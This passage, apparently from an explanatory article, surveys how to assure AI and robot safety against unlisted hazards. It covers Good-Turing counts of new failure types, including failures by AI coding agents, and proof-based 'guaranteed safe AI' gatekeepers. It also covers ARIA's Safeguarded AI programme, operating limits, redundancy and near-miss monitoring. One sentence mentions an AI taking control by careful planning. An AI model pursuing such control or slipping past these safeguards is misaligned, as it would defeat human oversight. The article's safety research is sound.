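If the rate is 10% or higher, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever turning £1 into £20. Once the gambler has £20, the developer can stop testing and claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10%, however often anyone has checked the results.

Li and colleagues tested their full method on recordings of AI coding agents, in which an AI judge had sorted the failures into 538 types. The method needed an average of 3,045 sessions to establish that fewer than 10% of further sessions would contain a new type of failure. That is a modest assurance for so much testing, though the method gave tighter bounds than the standard one.

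### What the count leaves out

Good–Turing assumes that events are independent draws from the same conditions the system will face later, but real events often cluster. In an extreme case, if two cameras each logged every event, no type would appear only once and the estimate would fall to zero. Ordinary departures from independence may distort the estimate less. In *Forking* (2026), the estimate for natural text was 86% to 94% of the measured rate of new continuations.

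Li and colleagues can correct for changed conditions if they know how the conditions differ. If ramps make up 2% of test drives and 10% of real ones, each new failure on a ramp counts as five. Weighting cannot correct for a setting that the tests omitted entirely, such as the ferry.

The result also depends on how engineers define a type. If they describe each event to the nearest centimetre, all 10,000 may be unique, and the estimate would be 100%. If they record only "normal trip" and "collision", and each has happened at least twice, the estimate is zero. If they don't record whether floors are wet, they will classify the wet ramp as "ramp" and count it as familiar. As a practical rule, Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it.

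A model may learn little about an event that appears only a few times in its training data. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore extends the estimate to situations that appear fewer than a chosen number of times.

The calculation does not account for severity, so the 0.6% could consist of odd parcels and new paint colours, or include a fatal accident. Li and colleagues acknowledge that sampling cannot put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

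### A proof about a model

The argument for "guaranteed safe AI" starts from these weaknesses of testing. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that a driverless car's test record could stop being a good guide if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars. They propose that developers of high-risk AI should instead provide a quantitative guarantee, using three components:

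- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The delivery robot's specification might be that it never drives off the dock. If the world model treats every floor as dry, the verifier can prove that a robot moving at 2 metres per second will stop in time if it brakes half a metre from the edge. The proof is valid, but the robot will still go over the edge on a wet floor.

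Dalrymple and colleagues want models to be conservative where knowledge is poor. An engineer who cannot say how likely each level of friction is could require a proof for every coefficient from 0.05 to 0.6. The robot would then have to start braking about 4.1 metres from the edge, a distance that allows for water, oil and many other slippery substances without anyone having to list them. The model can also allow for a whole set of possible movements by a person instead of predicting one. Neither method protects against anything outside the chosen range or set, and a robot that allows for everything may be unable to do its job.

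They also want the guarantee to account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is safe in the model for $n$ steps is safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in 1,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 100 steps. For unlisted hazards, $\epsilon$ is hard to find because data from familiar floors do not show how often the model will be wrong on unfamiliar ones.

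Human audit is their third safeguard. They rank approaches to world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. A trained black-box simulator, which is roughly what RoboJEPA and Dreamer 4 use, is at Level 1. Level 3 requires cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited. An expert can check a written equation for friction far more easily than half a million numbers in a latent state. But it is harder to notice that an equation is missing, just as it was harder for the mechanics to notice what was missing from the diagram of car faults.

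Critics doubt that adequate models are possible. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs concern symbols rather than the physical world, that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues accept part of this, noting that even with perfect knowledge of physics, we couldn't tell whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

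They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are fair, but this exposes only the assumptions that somebody has written down. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This may hold for an AI that takes control by careful planning, but it does not help with accidents, such as a robot sliding off a dock, because they can happen without the robot having an accurate model.

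### The Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has moved away from physical hazards for now. The £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical settings behind a mathematical "gatekeeper". It has since dropped plans to develop specialised AI for this purpose and moved the £18 million planned for that work to software tools for modelling and proof.

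In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, explains that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that will test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, but existing projects of this kind will be completed.

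There is good reason to expect progress in software. Ammann cites seL4, a small operating-system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, which withstood sustained attacks by testers on systems that included a crewed helicopter. But engineers cannot describe a wet warehouse as exactly as they can describe a program's code. Success in cybersecurity would show that AI can reduce the work of producing proofs, but not whether a model of the physical world has left out a hazard. Ammann acknowledges that as proofs scale up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. Those running the programme still hope to extend the work to physical systems, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

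### Protection without naming the hazard

A safety case can also argue that an accident is unlikely, or its harm limited, whatever the cause. One way is to restrict where the system operates. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed to operate in. A robot restricted to one warehouse will never drive on a rolling ferry deck, even if nobody thought of that hazard.

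Whether a restriction rules out the wet ramp depends on its wording. "Slopes up to 10°, wet or dry" permits the ramp because it approves each factor separately. A rule that permits only the combinations of slope and surface condition the robot has already driven on excludes it. The stricter rule makes the robot less useful, and it works only if the robot can recognise wet floors. Waymo's limits on driving in flood-prone places show that operators can also use weather data to impose such restrictions from outside.

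Physical margins can work even when the robot doesn't recognise the hazard. A strong kerb along the dock will stop a slow robot that has slipped on water or oil, or whose software has failed, so the designer has to anticipate a fall from the dock but not everything that could cause it.

Acting slowly gives people and machines more time to respond. A vehicle can drive slowly, though that did not save the car in San Antonio, and an operator can introduce a system gradually. Suppose an unlisted hazard causes each robot to have an accident about once every 100 days, and engineers need a week to find the cause. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have about 70 accidents in that week, while a trial with five robots would probably have none. The trial would take about 20 days on average to reveal the hazard, so a few days without an accident would not be enough to justify expanding it.

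Independent safeguards can make failure much rarer. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if two components do the same job and each fails independently once in 1,000 cases, both fail together once in a million. But if both miss the same hazard in one case out of 2,000, the combined failure rate cannot be lower than that. Wang and colleagues warn that components with shared data and representations can fail together. A second neural network trained on the same recordings is therefore a poor backup for the first. A mechanical switch that cuts the motor when a wheel drops over an edge is a better one, because it works even if both networks mistake the drop for floor.

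Reports of near misses can reveal a hazard before it injures anyone. The field monitoring that Reichenbächer and colleagues describe can record emergency reactions and unexpected takeovers by a driver. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report on their vehicles in service. For the delivery robot, engineers could log every unexpected wheel slip and every stop that ended closer to an edge than planned. Such events are more common than falls, so they give engineers more to investigate and more types of event to count. Some hazards will still cause an accident without a near miss first, so the dock also needs a kerb.
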